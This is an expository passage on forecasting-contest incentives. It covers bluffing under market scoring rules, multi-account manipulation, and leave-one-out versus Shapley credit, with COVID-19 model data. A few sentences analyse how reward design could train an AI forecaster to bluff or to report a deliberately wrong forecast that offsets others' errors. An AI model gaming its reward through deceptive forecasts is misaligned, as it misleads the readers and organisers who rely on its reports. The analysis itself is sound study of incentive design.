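To bluff, Forecaster 1 moves the forecast from 50% to 30%, as if the trial report were bad, and expects to lose 25.7 points on that move. Forecaster 3 wrongly infers that the report was bad, combines this with the factory news, and moves the forecast to 50% if the news is good or 10% if it is bad. Forecaster 1 can work out the factory news from that move and corrects the forecast to 90% or 50%, respectively, which earns 43.9 points on average.

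This also misleads readers of the forecast. If they look before the correction, they see 30% for a drug with a 70% chance, or 50% for a drug with a 90% chance. If the question closes before forecaster 1 returns, the wrong number becomes the final forecast.

Forecaster 2 would spoil the plan, because forecaster 2 has read the same trial report, can see that the move to 30% is false, and can collect an expected 33.9 points by moving to 70% before forecaster 3 acts. So a forecaster who adds nothing when everyone is honest can still be useful, because anyone who lies about information that someone else may also hold risks losing points.

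Forecaster 3 would not go on believing every move either. Chen and colleagues use an example with two coin flips to work out what happens when both sides reason about this. Alice and Bob each privately see one coin, and they forecast whether both came up heads. Alice moves, then Bob, then Alice again. To keep the problem manageable, Alice can open only honestly or as though her coin showed heads.

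With fair coins the price starts at 25%. If Alice has tails, she knows the answer is no. When *b* = 100, honestly moving the price to 0% guarantees her 28.8 points, while pretending to have heads by moving it to 50% loses her 40.5 points.

If Bob has tails, he moves the price to 0% and Alice can't recover what she lost by bluffing. If he has heads, he raises the price and she profits by lowering it to 0%. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, Alice bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. Bob suspects this, so he raises the price only to 75% when he has heads. Correcting the price then earns Alice 138.6 points half of the time. After subtracting her initial loss, she averages 28.8 points by bluffing, the same as by being honest.

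### When forecasters rush and when they wait

The two expected payments add up to 18.4 points for every plan in the table of forecaster 1's plans, because the final price is always correct and the organiser pays only for the change from the starting price to the final one. Anything forecaster 1 gains by timing or deception therefore comes out of forecaster 3's payment. Forecaster 1's best plan is the one that makes forecaster 3's clue worth as little as possible.

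*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) shows that under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's expected pay equals the conditional mutual information between what they reveal and the outcome, given everything revealed earlier. This quantity measures how much learning what the forecaster reveals reduces uncertainty about the outcome, beyond what earlier moves have already made known. With this rule, the scheme comes closest to paying literally for added information.

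The formula gives a price for any clue at any point in the sequence. The table shows the results for four pairs of clues with *b* = 100.

| Two clues | Expected pay for the clue revealed first | Expected pay for the clue revealed second |
|---|---|---|
| The same trial report twice | 8.2 | 0 |
| Trial report and factory news as independent evidence (two good signs mean 84%) | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Trial report and factory news as in the example (two good signs mean 90%) | 8.2 | 10.2 |
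| Two random bits, when the question is whether they match | 0 | 69.3 |

In the top two rows, each clue is worth less once the other is public. Economists call such clues substitutes, and their holders want to reveal them immediately, before somebody else takes the credit. In the bottom two rows, each clue is worth more once the other is public. Such clues are complements, and their holders want to wait.

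Changing the 84% in the drug example to 90% reverses the advice on whether to move first or second. In the 90% version, the forecaster who moved first earned more when the regulator approved the drug, 33.6 against 25.1, but the forecaster who moves second earns more on average across good and bad signs, approvals and refusals.

Chen and colleagues prove the result for two broad families of clues. In one, the truth is already fixed and each forecaster sees a separate effect of it. Their example is a batch of products made from either good or poor materials, where each customer knows only whether their own item broke. Once the quality of the materials is known, learning that one customer's item broke doesn't help predict whether another's did. These clues are substitutes, and when the number of moves is fixed, the only equilibrium is for each forecaster to bet honestly at the first opportunity.

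In the other family, the private facts are unrelated to one another and together produce the outcome, as votes produce an election result, which makes them complements. If anyone can trade more than once, honest betting is not an equilibrium. If there is no fixed last trade, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades.

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) extends this to clues of any kind. If the clues are strict substitutes, every equilibrium is a rush, in which each forecaster reveals everything before the next newcomer's first chance to move. If they are strict complements, forecasters hold back as long as possible. The converses also hold. For example, if the clues are not substitutes in the strong sense, there is some order of arrival for which no equilibrium is a rush.

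In their example of forecasting rain, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky give overlapping information, so each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Temperature and dew point are each weak evidence alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together, so each makes the other more valuable.

Chen and Waggoner show that an organiser cannot, in general, choose a scoring rule that turns every set of clues into substitutes. Real information may not fit neatly into either category, substitutes or complements. Kong and Schoenebeck cite their earlier work, in which the holder of a single bit does best to reveal part of it immediately and part at the very end.

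Chen and colleagues partly solve this by shrinking payments with every round of trading. A forecaster who bluffs then loses money at full stakes and wins it back at lower ones. Chen and colleagues prove that when two forecasters have independent clues, the price approaches the fully informed probability at an exponential rate. The drawback is that genuine news arriving late also earns less.

### When everyone agrees and the price is wrong

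In the matching-bits row, the clue revealed first earns nothing, so trading may never start. Conitzer uses this example to show that markets can fail even when everyone is honest. Alice sees a random bit, 0 or 1, Bob sees another, and the question is whether the bits match. Together they know the answer for certain, but each alone thinks the chance of a match is 50%, whichever bit they see. Neither has any reason to move the price from 50%, and neither can learn anything when the other doesn't move it.

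Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus and show that it cannot happen with conditionally independent clues, like those about product quality. With such clues, if each of *n* forecasters could expect to earn at most ε by revealing what they still hold, the information missing from the price is worth at most *n* × ε. If ten forecasters could each expect to earn less than a point, the missing information is worth less than ten points. This bound does not hold for complements. Alice and Bob could each expect to earn nothing, even though the information missing from the price is worth 69.3 points.

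A small change to the odds removes the deadlock. Conitzer supposes that Bob's bit is 1 with probability 51%. If Alice holds a 1, she moves the price up to 51%, and if she holds a 0, she moves it down to 49%. Bob infers her bit from the direction of the move and sets the price to the right answer.

However, that lets Alice bluff. Say both bits are 1 and the organiser accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. If Alice is honest, she earns 2.0 points and Bob earns 67.2. Suppose instead that she moves the forecast to 49%. Bob concludes that she holds a 0 and that the bits differ, so he moves the forecast to 0.1%. Alice then moves it to 99.9%. She gains about 689 points and Bob loses 619, while the organiser pays 69 in either case.

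*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) gives a more realistic example of the deadlock. A political analyst knows whether a candidate's result in the Iowa caucus will match their result in the general election, and a local caucus-goer knows who will win Iowa. Neither knows what the other knows, so both value a bet on the election at 50 cents.

If the organiser also opens a market on Iowa, the caucus-goer moves that price, and the analyst reads it and moves the election price. Asking about intermediate events can therefore bring out information that the main question alone would not.

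The logarithmic rule suits such linked questions. Hanson proves that a bet on the election conditional on an Iowa win leaves the probability of an Iowa win unchanged. For a given *b*, covering every combination of the linked events also costs the organiser no more than covering each event separately. However, updating the prices can require enormous computation, and Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan show that guaranteeing a fully informative market may take too many questions to be practical.

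*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) identifies which questions are safe from deadlock. These questions are called separable. A question is not separable if, under some set of starting beliefs, every forecaster would state the same probability whatever they had privately seen, even though their pooled information would sometimes give a different one. The matching-bits question is therefore not separable.

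For a separable question, the price converges in every equilibrium to the probability that the pooled information supports. This holds for any strictly proper score and any starting price, even if traders bluff or delay. For a question that isn't separable, there are starting beliefs and an equilibrium in which the price never converges to that probability.

The argument uses a hypothetical outsider who watches every move and knows everyone's strategy. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled without identifying the right value, then by separability at least one forecaster would still hold useful information and could keep making a profit by correcting the price. Passing up that profit forever would not be an equilibrium strategy.

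A question passes the test if the pooled forecast is a sum of the forecasters' separate clues, or rises steadily with that sum. The drug example passes because each good sign adds 40 percentage points. The two-coin question also passes, because it pays out in exactly one combination of coins. So bluffing can delay the right answer to both questions but not prevent it, as long as trading continues.

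The guarantee describes the price after an unlimited number of moves, not the price on any particular day. It assumes that forecasters share the same starting beliefs and reason perfectly from them. Ostrovsky left open whether an equilibrium always exists when payments do not shrink over time.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) show that small changes in forecasters' private information can destroy separability, and explore letting forecasters acquire more information as a remedy. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) find that a market can fail to combine forecasters' information even on separable questions when some forecasters have vague beliefs and dislike betting on uncertain odds. The organiser's starting price can then influence the market's final price. An experiment with prediction markets confirmed both effects.

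### AI forecasters with many moves and many accounts

It is unclear how well equilibrium theory predicts the behaviour of language models. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated classic market experiments with language models in place of people. The models' markets converged more slowly than human ones, or not at all. These were double auctions, in which buyers and sellers must find each other, so some of the difficulty might disappear when a formula accepts every trade. But forecaster 3 has to infer the clue behind a price move, which is at least as demanding as trading in those auctions.

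*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a simulated market for a single asset. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price tracked the asset's true value more closely. But random traders are a weak baseline, and the benefit depended on the models sharing accurate information. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about combining information that different models hold privately.

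An AI forecaster may also stop trading before the price reaches its own belief. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) ran ten language-model agents under the logarithmic rule with *b* = 100 and gave each $100. An agent bet only when its confidence exceeded the price, and it spent a share of its money equal to the difference between the two. The paper describes this as a rule of thumb, not the best strategy.

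In the drug example, forecaster 1 believes 70%, sees 50% and spends $20, which moves the price only to 59%. Forecaster 2, with the same trial report, then moves it to 63% and earns about $6.90 if the regulator approves. The scheme should prevent double payment for the same information, but some remains here because forecaster 1 left part of that information out of the price. A contest can avoid this by asking each AI for a probability, instead of how many shares to buy, and setting the posted figure to that probability.

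Running many accounts doesn't multiply the reward for a clue. An operator who moves the price from 50% to 60% with one account and from 60% to 70% with another earns 18.2 and 15.4 points, which add up to the 33.6 points for a single move from 50% to 70%. Under separate scoring against 50%, every account that reported 70% would earn the full 33.6 points.

That protection depends on collecting losses. Suppose one account moves the price from 50% to 90% and another, under the same operator, moves it straight back. The first account gains 58.8 points if the regulator approves and loses 160.9 if it refuses, and the second gets the opposite result. If deposits cover the losses, the operator breaks even. Without deposits, the operator can abandon the losing account and keep the other's winnings without having supplied any information. Free starting balances for new accounts create the same problem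 on a smaller scale.

Extra accounts also defeat the simplest defence against bluffing, which is to allow one move per account. That rule relies on the fact that a forecaster who moves only once does best by reporting its true probability. An operator with two accounts can move the forecast to 30% with one and correct it with the other. The rule therefore needs to apply to operators, which means checking who is behind each account.

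An organiser who uses these payments to train a model has more control than one who runs a public contest, because they can choose how to reward the model's moves. If the reward for a training run is the total from all the moves, the bluff in the drug example earns 18.3 points and honesty earns 8.2, so training could reinforce bluffing even if the model never planned to deceive anyone. If each move's reward depends only on that move, the opening lie has an expected reward of −25.7 and the honest move 8.2, so training would push towards honesty.

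Conitzer describes a more thorough change, in which forecasters report their evidence instead of a probability. The organiser goes through the reports in a fixed order, works out the probability from all the evidence so far, and pays each forecaster for the improvement their evidence brings. Alice and Bob would report their bits, and the forecast would go straight to the right answer. Since everyone reports once and at the same time, nobody can mislead another forecaster and then report again to profit from it.

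In 2009 Conitzer thought this was impractical because it was hard to imagine a mechanism that could turn arbitrary statements in ordinary language into a probability. Language models can now do that, but forecasters could earn more by swaying the model with persuasive writing or invented evidence than by finding real evidence. An organiser would have to check the reported evidence before paying for it, and the pay would still depend on the order in which the organiser counted the reports.

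## Dividing the credit for a combined forecast: leave-one-out and Shapley values

Under a market scoring rule, forecaster 1 earned either 33.6 points or nothing for the same clue, depending on who reported first. Many contests have no reporting order. A benchmark for AI systems, for example, usually collects every forecast by a deadline and then combines them, so the organiser has to divide the credit among the forecasters in some other way.

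To do that, the organiser needs to know what any group of forecasters is worth. Let *v*(*S*) be the score of the forecast made by combining the reports of group *S*, minus the score of the prior. A group with nobody in it has only the prior, so its value is zero. In the drug example, the values after an approval are:

| Group | Combined forecast | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 0 |
| Any one forecaster, or 1 and 2 together | 70% | 33.6 |
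| 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or all three | 90% | 58.8 |

These figures assume that the organiser knows each forecaster's clue and can work out what the clues imply together.

### Leave-one-out credit

The simplest rule compares the whole group with the group minus one member. If *N* is the set of all forecasters, the leave-one-out credit of forecaster *i* is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

Without forecaster 1, the organiser would still have the trial report from forecaster 2 and would still reach 90%, so forecaster 1 gets zero. Forecaster 2 gets zero for the same reason. Without forecaster 3, the forecast would fall to 70%, so forecaster 3 gets 58.8 − 33.6 = 25.1 points (the figures are rounded).

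The three credits add up to 25.1, but the group's forecast is worth 58.8. Nobody gets credit for the other 33.6 points, which are the whole value of the trial report. The organiser could safely drop either forecaster 1 or forecaster 2, as their zero credits suggest, but dropping both would lose the report.

Leave-one-out credit can also add up to more than the combined forecast is worth. In the matching-bits example, neither Alice nor Bob knows anything useful alone, but together they know the answer, which is worth 69.3 points. The group would lose all 69.3 points if either of them left, so each gets credit for the full amount. The organiser therefore awards 138.6 points, twice what the forecast is worth.

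### Shapley credit

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always add up to the group's exact value. Each forecaster's share is the improvement it brings when it joins those already added, averaged over every possible order of joining. With three forecasters, there are six orders.

| Order of arrival | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Forecaster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
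| 1, 2, 3 | 33.6 | 0 | 25.1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 33.6 | 0 | 25.1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 33.6 | 25.1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 33.6 | 25.1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 25.1 | 0 | 33.6 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 25.1 | 33.6 |
| **Average** | **15.4** | **15.4** | **28.0** |

Each row adds up to 58.8, so the averages do too. If the regulator refuses the drug, the credits are −35.3, −35.3 and −90.3. They add up to −160.9, which is what the 90% forecast would then score against the prior.

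There is no need to list the orders, because what a forecaster adds depends only on who is already there. With *n* forecasters, the credit of forecaster *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty one, and *s* is the number of forecasters in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. For forecaster 1 it is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the other two together. The credit is therefore 33.6/3 + 0/6 + 25.1/6 + 0/3 = 15.4.

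The main argument for this formula is that it is the only rule that satisfies four requirements, or axioms, at once. Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021), in *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, state these axioms for groups of machine-learning models, and the same axioms apply directly to forecasters.

| Axiom | What it requires | Does leave-one-out satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Null | A forecaster who adds nothing to any group gets zero | Yes |
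| Efficiency | The credits add up to the value of the whole group | No |
| Symmetry | Two forecasters who add the same amount to every group get the same credit | Yes |
| Linearity | Credit over several questions is the sum of the credits on each | Yes |

Linearity lets an organiser compute credits question by question and add them up at the end of a contest.

The null axiom gives zero credit only to a forecaster who adds nothing to any group. Forecaster 2 adds nothing once forecaster 1 has reported, but adds 33.6 points to an empty group, so the axiom doesn't apply and forecaster 2 gets 15.4 points. An organiser might prefer to give no credit for information that somebody else also supplied, but that conflicts with efficiency. If forecasters 1 and 2 were the only participants, each would be redundant given the other, so both would get zero for a forecast worth 33.6 points.

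### When honest reporting pays

Conitzer turned these ways of dividing credit into payment schemes and asked when honest reporting would be a forecaster's best strategy. In each scheme, forecasters report their evidence and the organiser works out the probability.

| Scheme | What each forecaster is paid for | Total paid in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Their own evidence, scored against the prior | 100.9 |
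| Marginal | The improvement on everyone earlier in a fixed order | 58.8 |
| Shapley | The marginal payment, averaged over all orders | 58.8 |
| Pivotal | The improvement on everyone else's combined evidence (leave-one-out) | 25.1 |

Under all four schemes, a forecaster who knows only their own evidence maximizes their expected payment by reporting honestly, as long as the others do too. Under the pivotal scheme, no report does better than an honest one, even for a forecaster who has learned everyone else's evidence.

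The difference matters when forecasters learn each other's clues. Suppose forecaster 1 hears about the factory inspection and reports it along with the trial report. Under the Shapley scheme, forecaster 1's credit rises from 15.4 to 28.0, while the credit of forecaster 3, the original source of the clue, falls from 28.0 to 15.4. The combined forecast doesn't change. Under the pivotal scheme, forecaster 1 gets nothing either way and so has no reason to gather other forecasters' clues. But if forecaster 1 reports the inspection anyway, forecaster 3 also gets nothing, because the combined forecast no longer depends on forecaster 3's report.

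The pivotal scheme works because forecaster *i* can't influence the baseline, which is the forecast without *i*. So *i* does best when the combined forecast scores as well as possible, and the score is proper. The organiser could instead pay everyone the combined forecast's full score. That gives the same incentive, but it would pay out 176.3 points in the drug example and reward people who contributed nothing.

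Conitzer also shows that only the pivotal scheme has both of these properties. If only one forecaster reports anything, that forecaster is paid for the improvement on the prior. And if one forecaster alone reports two clues, the payment equals what they would get for reporting only the first, plus what they would get for reporting the second when somebody else has already supplied the first. Any scheme with both properties must pay nothing for a clue that the others have already reported, so the Shapley scheme cannot have both.

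The results depend on the organiser interpreting silence correctly. In Conitzer's example, an event has a 50% chance, and if it were going to happen, a forecaster would learn of it in advance half the time. If the forecaster hears nothing, the probability falls to one in three, so an organiser who treated "no information" as 50% would compute the wrong forecast. Conitzer solves this by including what each forecaster would have heard in the description of what might be true.

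### When forecasters report only a probability

Conitzer's results don't apply to most contests, which collect probabilities and combine them with a fixed rule. In the drug example, the median stays at 70% whichever forecaster is left out, so every leave-one-out credit is zero. The Shapley value gives each forecaster 11.2 points, a third of the 33.6 total, so forecaster 3 gets no extra credit for having a different clue.

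Honest reporting also stops being the best strategy. Suppose the organiser averages three forecasts and awards leave-one-out credit by the log score. You think an event is 70% likely and expect the other two forecasters to say 60%. Reporting 70% makes the average 63.3% and gives you an expected credit of 1.2 points. Reporting 90% makes the average 70%, which raises your expected credit to 2.2 points. If all three forecasters believe 70% and each expects the other two to say 60%, they all report 90%, and the combined forecast is 20 percentage points above what any of them believes.

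No adjustment removes this problem completely. In *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025), Vitali and Pinson explain why, using a 2008 theorem by Lambert and colleagues. If a payment rule makes honesty the best strategy and never raises one forecaster's pay because another's score improved, each payment must be a sum of separate terms, one for each forecaster's individual score. If the organiser also wants to treat everyone alike and pay out exactly a fixed sum, the only rule left pays each forecaster an equal share, adjusted for how their accuracy compares with the average of the others. A forecaster's contribution depends on how the forecasts interact, so a rule that rewards contribution must lack at least one of these properties.

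Vitali and Pinson prioritized honest reporting and a fixed budget, and tested their rule on forecasts of Belgian offshore wind power from nine models, each combining one of three weather services with one of three machine-learning methods. The drawback was that pay did not closely follow a model's weight in the combined forecast. One model had a large weight but ranked eighth in total pay. Another earned almost as much as the top earner despite having a small weight for most of the year, at least in the upper and lower parts of the forecast range. In any month, the best-paid and worst-paid models were within 1% to 3% of each other, which gives forecasters little reason to improve.

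To pay for contribution without inviting exaggeration, the organiser therefore has to collect evidence. Conitzer proposed dividing the work between two groups. The first group has relevant evidence, and its members take turns describing it in ordinary language. After each report, the second group, who are good at judging probabilities, update a shared forecast. The organiser pays the first group according to how much each report improved the forecast, and the second group by a market scoring rule.

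The design uses a fixed order because leave-one-out credit needs a separate forecast with each piece of evidence left out, and a person who has read everything can't forget one piece. A language model can make a fresh forecast from any subset of the evidence. With ten pieces, leave-one-out credit takes eleven forecasts per question, while Shapley credit takes 1,024, or 1,023 if the prior is already known.

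### What ten COVID-19 models added

Researchers have applied both rules to real forecasts, most thoroughly in epidemiology. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts from more than 90 research groups, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the result as its official short-term forecast. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, measured how much ten of the hub's models added to combined forecasts of deaths in the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead, over 109 weeks from November 2020 to November 2022.

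Each forecast gave 23 points of a probability distribution, such as the number that deaths had a 5% chance of falling below. The researchers combined the models by averaging each point across them. They scored the results with the weighted interval score, which is measured in deaths and penalises distributions that are too wide or in the wrong place. Lower scores are better, and a model's credit is the average amount by which it reduces the score.

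| Model | Weighted interval score | Shapley credit | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 2.81 | 0.71 |
| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 3.11 | 0.92 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 42.8 | 1.87 | 0.17 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | 1.06 | −0.21 |
| CU-select | 47.3 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 49.8 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 52.1 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
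| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 52.6 | −0.13 | −0.70 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.94 | −1.00 |

More accurate models generally added more to the combined forecast, but not always. The most accurate model got less credit than the second most accurate under both rules, and the USC model added more than the MOBS model despite being less accurate.

Three models had positive Shapley credit but negative leave-one-out credit. Each improved the forecast on average when added to a group of other models, but the other nine combined would have done slightly better without it. Leave-one-out credit was lower than Shapley credit for every model except the worst. It counts only what a model adds to the full set of other models, when there is least left to add.

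The most accurate model in the table is not the one with the most credit, partly because a model gets the worst score for any forecast it missed. BPagano-RtDriven submitted every forecast, while Karlen-pypm submitted 93.6% of them. When Kim and colleagues dropped the missing forecasts or gave them an average score, Karlen-pypm was both the most accurate model and the one with the most credit. Other models still ranked differently on the two measures. With missing forecasts dropped, the MOBS model was fourth for accuracy and seventh for leave-one-out credit, while the USC model was sixth for accuracy and fourth for credit.

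### Does an offsetting error count as information?

The most extreme mismatch between a model's score and its credit occurred in one week's forecasts for Massachusetts. On 27 November 2021, nine models forecast COVID-19 deaths in the state four weeks later. Most forecasts were somewhat too low, but CovidAnalytics-DELPHI's was much too high. Its score of 123.4 was the worst of the nine, compared with 20.4 for Karlen-pypm. Yet DELPHI had the highest leave-one-out credit, because it was the only model that erred upwards and so pulled the average towards the true figure.

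A simulation in the same paper gives an extreme example. The true value is zero on average, forecaster 1 always predicts −1, and forecaster 2 always predicts −0.5. The organiser averages the forecasts and uses squared error. If forecaster 3 always predicts 1.5, the errors cancel exactly, and the credits can be worked out by hand.

| | Forecast | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
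| Forecaster 2 | −0.5 | 0.06 |
| Forecaster 3 | 1.5 | 0.56 |

The least accurate forecaster gets the most credit and the most accurate gets the least. If forecaster 3 gave the best possible forecast, zero, its credit would fall to 0.31. An AI system trained on this reward would learn to forecast 1.5 even if its information showed that the answer was zero. Its forecasts would then be bad when used without the others.

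The same thing happens with confidence. In another simulation, two forecasters have the right average but are too confident. A third forecaster then adds the most when it is far too unsure, with a spread 1.8 times the true one.

None of this is information about the outcome. An organiser with past data could see that forecaster 1 is always 1 too low and forecaster 2 always 0.5 too low, and correct both without forecaster 3, who would then have nothing to add.

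The Massachusetts case is harder to judge. DELPHI may have tended to forecast too many deaths, or it may have captured something about that December that the other models didn't. One week isn't enough to tell which. An organiser can find out by correcting each model's forecasts for its average error in earlier weeks, then recomputing the credit over many later weeks. Any credit that remains comes from information about particular weeks.

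If a contest's only goal is the best combined forecast, it may reasonably pay a forecaster for an error that offsets the others' errors when it has no past data for correcting them. If the goal is to reward information, the contest should correct the other forecasts first, just as it should correct a market price for overconfidence before testing whether a forecaster adds to it.

A method can also earn credit by stating uncertainty better. In *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024) compared and combined three statistical methods for turning single-number price forecasts into probability distributions, then computed Shapley values on German and Spanish data. The method whose behaviour varied most contributed most. Because all three methods started from the same price forecasts, its larger contribution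 can't reflect additional information about the electricity market.

### Using credit to weight the crowd

An organiser can use credit to improve the next forecast as well as to reward the last one. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, call their version the contribution-weighted model. It has three steps:

1. For each resolved question, score the crowd's average forecast with and without a given forecaster. Average the difference over the questions that forecaster answered.
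2. Drop everyone whose average contribution is zero or negative.
3. Forecast new questions with a weighted average of the rest, in which each person's weight is proportional to their contribution.

They argue that weighting people by contribution should work better than weighting them by accuracy, because forecasters' errors are highly correlated. Nearly everyone scores well on an easy question and badly on one with a surprising outcome, so individual accuracy scores differ little. Contribution is largest for those who are right when most of the crowd is wrong.

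They tested the idea on 1,233 volunteers who forecast current events on a public website, and on 13 years of professional economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. In both tests, contribution weights beat an unweighted average and weights based on individual accuracy.

*Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test in a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. The model held up when the researchers added hypothetical malicious forecasters, removed people at random or shortened the track records. It did better when forecasters had received training or worked in teams. Slides from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in the tournament, describe a simulated crowd of 15 contributors with 40 practice questions. This crowd cost 46% less and scored 93.97 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

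These weights are useful only if past performance predicts future performance. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.7 between a forecaster's accuracy in one tournament season and their accuracy in the next. The correlation with the accuracy of any single forecast was only 0.12 to 0.14. A track record is therefore a good reason to give a forecaster more weight over a season, but not to trust them on a single question.

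New contests have no track records, and a geopolitical question can take months to resolve. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) proposes estimating each person's accuracy in the meantime by comparing forecasters' reports with one another. The organiser can use these estimates as early weights, but they don't measure how much each person contributes to the combined forecast.

### Choosing the combining rule

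Credit for a combined forecast depends on how the organiser combines the individual forecasts. Suppose two forecasters say 60%, a third says 90%, and the event happens. The average is 70%, or 60% without the third forecaster, whose leave-one-out credit is therefore 100 × ln(0.7/0.6) = 15.4 points. The median is 60% with or without the third forecaster, so their leave-one-out credit is zero. Their Shapley value under the median is still 27.0 points, because the 90% forecast changes the median in smaller groups.

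In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, median forecasts were generally more accurate than averages, which a few extreme forecasts can distort. But the median mostly ignores a lone dissenter, who may be the only forecaster with new information. It also doesn't protect the crowd from a majority of weak forecasters, as Metaculus's summer results showed for the full team of bots.

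If the weights come from past data, the organiser must also decide how to weight the remaining forecasters when one is left out. Keeping their old weights in the same proportions is simple. Relearning the weights is a fairer test of what the group would have done without the missing forecaster, but it multiplies the work. Kim, Ray and Reich used equal weights and left weighted combinations for later research.

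### Handling missing forecasts

*modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software package in R that computes both kinds of credit. When a model misses a forecast, the package can drop that question from the model's average, give the model the lowest credit any other model got on the question, or give it the others' average credit.

Their worked example shows how much the choice matters. On a single date, three models forecast flu hospitalisations in two states for two later weeks, giving four questions. The researchers deleted one forecast from each of MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH and PSI-DICE. The table gives the average leave-one-out credit, measured as the reduction in error in hospital admissions.

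| Model | Drop the question | Lowest credit | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-DICE | 37.2 | −17.6 | 27.9 |
| Flusight-baseline | 28.4 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | −75.0 | −61.1 | −56.3 |

PSI-DICE ranks first if the organiser ignores its missing forecast, but its credit is negative if the organiser gives it the lowest credit on the missed question. The same penalty raises the score of MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH. That model missed a question with small errors, where even the lowest credit was better than its usual result, while PSI-DICE missed one with large errors, where the lowest credit was −182. An organiser who wants to penalise missing forecasts should use a fixed penalty, which doesn't depend on how hard the missed question turned out to be.

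Dropping the question also lets forecasters cheat by skipping questions on which they expect to make the combined forecast worse. That may suit a contest in which people answer only what they know about. In a benchmark of AI systems, the organiser can avoid the problem by requiring an answer to every question and treating any missing answer as if the system had submitted the public baseline.

Vitali and Pinson's method limits the effect of missing submissions on the combined forecast by learning from past data how to shift weight to the remaining forecasters when particular ones are absent. On the wind forecasts, with a quarter of submissions missing at random, its error was within 3% of its error with none missing. With half missing, the error was 3% to 7% higher, but still lower than the best single model's. With three-quarters or more missing, the best single model was better. Forecasters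 earned nothing for sessions they missed, and their long-term scores fell.

### Computing Shapley values for many forecasters

With *n* forecasters there are 2ⁿ possible groups. Ten forecasters form 1,023 non-empty groups, few enough to evaluate easily, but the R package takes more than 20 minutes for more than 12 models, even with only five questions. Leave-one-out credit needs only *n* + 1 combined forecasts, so it remains practical for hundreds of forecasters.

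Forecasts on yes/no questions are much quicker to combine and score than the distributions that epidemiologists use, so an efficient program could compute exact Shapley values for perhaps 20 forecasters. A contest with 274 bots, like Metaculus's, would have about 3 × 10⁸² possible groups of forecasters.

The usual solution is to sample random orders. For each order, the program adds the forecasters one at a time and records how much each improves the combined forecast. A forecaster's estimated credit is its average improvement across the sampled orders. As Rozemberczki and Sarkar note, the work grows with the number of forecasters times the number of sampled orders, instead of doubling with each new forecaster. The improvements in any order add up to the group's full value, so the estimated credits do too.

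Averaging over more random orders gives a more precise estimate. In the drug example, forecaster 1's improvement is 33.6, 25.1 or zero depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 15.7. The standard error is therefore about 1.6 points with 100 random orders and about 0.16 with 10,000. Faster formulas exist, including the one Rozemberczki and Sarkar use, but they apply to votes in which a group is either right or wrong, not to scores for probabilities.

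The R package computes leave-one-out credit by default, so anyone who wants Shapley values should check its settings. If the user asks for all groups, the default gives every group the same weight, whereas the Shapley formula gives each group size the same total weight. With ten models, nearly half of the groups that a model could join have four or five members, so the default gives those two sizes nearly half the total weight.

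### Small groups and the starting forecast

Shapley values give each group size the same weight, so the credit is sensitive to very small groups, whose forecasts are often erratic. In the Massachusetts data, Kim, Ray and Reich found that a model's credit varied most across small groups, especially in weeks when some models were much better than others. The credit changed little when they removed one or two models from the full set. In the drug example, 11.2 of forecaster 1's 15.4 points come from the orders in which forecaster 1 arrives first and is compared only with the prior.

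The epidemiologists had no forecast to use for a group with no members, so they left that group out and adjusted the weights. As a result, the credits no longer add up to the full group's improvement over a prior. In the drug example, their formula gives credits of 6.3, 6.3 and 25.1 points, which total 37.7. Kim, Ray and Reich suggest using a simple baseline forecast for the empty group in future.

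For yes/no questions, a public forecast can serve as the starting forecast, and in some cases the two rules then give the same credit. Suppose a market price of 70% already reflects the trial report, and the organiser includes that price in every group as the starting forecast. Forecasters 1 and 2 then add nothing to any group, and forecaster 3 adds 25.1 points to each. Leave-one-out and Shapley both give credits of 0, 0 and 25.1, which add up to the full improvement on the price.

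## Giving more credit to earlier forecasts

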